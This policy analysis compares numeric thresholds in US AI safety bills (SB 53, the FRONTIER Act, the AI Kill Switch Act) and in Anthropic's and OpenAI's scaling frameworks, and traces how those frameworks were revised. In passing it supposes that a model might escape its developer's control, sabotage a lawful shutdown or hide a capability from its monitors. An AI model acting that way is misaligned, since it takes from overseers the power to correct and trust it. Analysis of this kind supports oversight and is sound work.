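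Copying a threshold into another bill can also change its effect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's finding that the wording of Anthropic's leaked draft bill mirrors that of California's SB 53. In SB 53, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion define the disasters that a company must plan for. The draft would instead use them to limit the government, which could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A threshold of 50 people may be reasonable for requiring a written plan but far too high for an emergency stop.

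The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower figure, but it allows emergency orders only after an incident has happened. However, a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown or hides a capability from its monitors would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set a precise threshold of 50 victims but leave the probability vague. Both define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" without saying how likely that is. A 1% chance of killing 60 people might qualify, while a 40% chance of killing 49 would not, although the second would kill about thirty times as many people on average. Anyone arguing that a model fell outside the law would do better to dispute the meaning of "material" than the number of victims.

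### Revenue, spending and who is covered

The first federal draft of 2026 came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it closely followed the state laws, including their definitions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the familiar revenue threshold of $500 million.

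A month later the two replaced it in their next U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but sorts developers mainly by how much they spend on AI. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion over three years and earned more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, and independent organisations would have to assess its safety work.

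Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, gave the usual reason for this, that small innovators should not have to deal with red tape (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A better reason is that a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model years before it sells much. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earns $20 million a year escapes California's heavier duties but counts as large under the FRONTIER Act. If it earned $10 million a year, it would escape both, because the bill kept a revenue test alongside the spending test. Keeping the revenue test seems odd, since having few customers does not make a model safer.

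Spending is also harder to define than revenue. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, which measures companies in a similar way, counts spending that standard accounting rules recognise and that went mostly on frontier AI research. The FRONTIER Act counts any amount attributable to developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, however the company books it. This broader definition makes it harder for companies to fall below the threshold by reclassifying costs, but officials will have to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre to count.

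The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap because it covers only companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If a company kept its most powerful model for internal use, the model would be outside the law, whatever it cost. But a company that trains no models could be covered if it earns enough from a system built on someone else's model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the Act's thresholds at least every two years, taking account of inflation, training costs and more efficient algorithms and hardware. It "may by regulation increase" the thresholds, but it would have no power to lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold measured in computing operations, so the department could respond to them only by leaving that threshold unchanged.

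Trahan has since revised the July text, so far without Obernolte's formal support, and the bill has two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence from an official for each advanced model before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

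The SAFE AI Act would also let officials require companies to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep to them. This would be the only cut-off in these laws that limits a rate rather than a level, and companies would specify it themselves. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, the largest training runs would be four to eight times as big if they kept growing at recent rates.

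### What the companies promised to measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all started with a rule to test a model again each time its effective compute grew by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing used in training, scaled up to account for better algorithms. OpenAI set the multiple at two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind at six.

Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the three rules, which call for a test when effective compute doubles, quadruples or grows sixfold, meant testing about every 2.3, 4.7 or 6 months. All three intervals are defensible, and the choice between them looks about as arbitrary as the choice between 50 and 100 deaths. The companies did not settle on one figure, presumably because nobody gained anything from matching.

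| Date | Policy | What happened to the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 1.0 | tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, beta | tests after every doubling; release only at "medium" risk or below |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | three months becomes six; the trigger for self-replication becomes a "checkpoint" |
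| March 2025 | Anthropic, 2.1 | separate thresholds for automating a junior researcher's work and for greatly speeding up AI progress |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Version 2 | frequent automated tests instead of the doubling rule; only "high" and "critical" levels remain |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | a narrower security standard for the next class of models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | no more firm promise to pause alone; a published Risk Report every three to six months |

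Some of these revisions have good explanations. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It argued that a longer interval would produce better tests. This is partly convincing, because a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a careful one two months later. OpenAI said that automated tests could keep up with more frequent releases. The doubling rule was also becoming hard to apply, because models had begun to improve through training in reasoning, and there is no agreed way to convert those gains into an equivalent amount of computing.

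Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards if a model came close to being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that calls for further testing if a model can do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company thought the earlier trigger was poorly chosen because a model that could copy itself wasn't necessarily dangerous enough to need those safeguards. This could well be right, but a company would also say it if the trigger had become inconvenient, and an outsider can't tell from the policy alone which was the reason for the change.

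### Two years of progress in one

The most ambitious number in Anthropic's policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold was an increase in the effective compute of the world's best model, over one year, equal to two years of average progress between 2018 and 2024. At 35-fold a year, that comes to

$$35^2\approx 1{,}200$$

which the policy rounded to 1,000. Anyone can repeat the derivation, and few of the numbers in AI rules can claim as much. But squaring the growth rate also magnifies any error in it. The analysis of Cotra's model used a figure of 10.7-fold growth a year, and with that the threshold would be a 114-fold increase, about a tenth as high.

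It is also hard to tell when AI progress has doubled in speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate, which is very close to the trigger, though METR was comparing the company with its own past rather than with the whole field. On the 35-fold baseline, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to growth of between about 100-fold and 43,000-fold in a year. The best available measurement is therefore too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the company is on.

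In Version 2, OpenAI set its "critical" level for self-improving AI at a fivefold acceleration, meaning that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that this continues for several months. A superhuman AI researcher would also meet the threshold. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. This is more drastic than what Anthropic's policy requires, which is some reason to set a higher threshold. Neither company explains in its policy why the danger should begin at a twofold or fivefold acceleration.

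By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job, so the company relied partly on the judgement of its staff. It asked 16 of them whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, and all said no. They were well placed to know, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

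Later that month, in Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. That promise had made the thresholds matter. The new version lists what the company will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter measures in the second list. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly said it was doing so.

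This is the regulators' game from the first section, with safety commitments in place of numbers. A company that expects its rivals to keep going may rationally keep going too, even if all of them would prefer to stop. But the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise knowing it had competitors. The promise was valuable only because it would hold even when it was hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR raised a more practical worry with Time, that without clear tripwires danger can build up gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

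One real argument for the change doesn't depend on rivals. If crossing a line means halting the business, the people who run the tests are under great pressure to find that the model is still below it. A milder consequence could lead them to measure more honestly. If it does, Anthropic's Risk Reports should start to include crossings that the company would once have had a strong motive to deny.

### Eight days in May 2025

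On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published Version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the security requirements of AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of safeguards. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Under the revision, the company no longer had to be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's parameters. Sophisticated insiders are roughly those employees who have or can get access to the systems that handle the parameters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out the change just after the release and argued that it could be a large reduction in the security required.

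The date is suspicious but proves little by itself. Anthropic released new models on six dates in 2025, so a day picked at random had about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release:

$$\frac{6\times 8}{365}\approx 0.13$$

The content of the change is better evidence for the critics, because of all the requirements in its policy, Anthropic loosened one that was about to apply for the first time.

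In the company's defense, the capability threshold did not move. Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could give dangerous help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Those safeguards include filters that cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. A company that was simply bending its rules to release a product would have declared the model safe. The narrower standard can also be defended on its merits, because protecting a secret from the engineers who work with it every day is extremely hard and may not be the best use of a security team's time.

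So the cut-off stayed the same while its requirements weakened. People who watch only the threshold will miss such changes, much as anyone who watched only NICE's £30,000 threshold would have missed the exceptions it added.

OpenAI's revision came even closer to a release but probably mattered less. OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025 and released o3, the first model under the new rules, the next day. That February, it had rated a product built on an early version of o3 as "medium" risk, and the old rules allowed the release of medium-risk models. Unless the final version of o3 was much more dangerous than the early one, it would have passed under both the old and new rules.

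Newer laws address such revisions only after they are made. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would also allow 30 days for the reasons. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic could have changed its policy on 14 May, released Opus 4 on 22 May and explained the change on 13 June. The FRONTIER Act is stricter with officials. If they raised a threshold, the change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. If Anthropic had followed the same delay, the old security standard would have applied to Opus 4 until 10 November, and the company would have had to meet it, postpone the release or admit to breaking its own policy.
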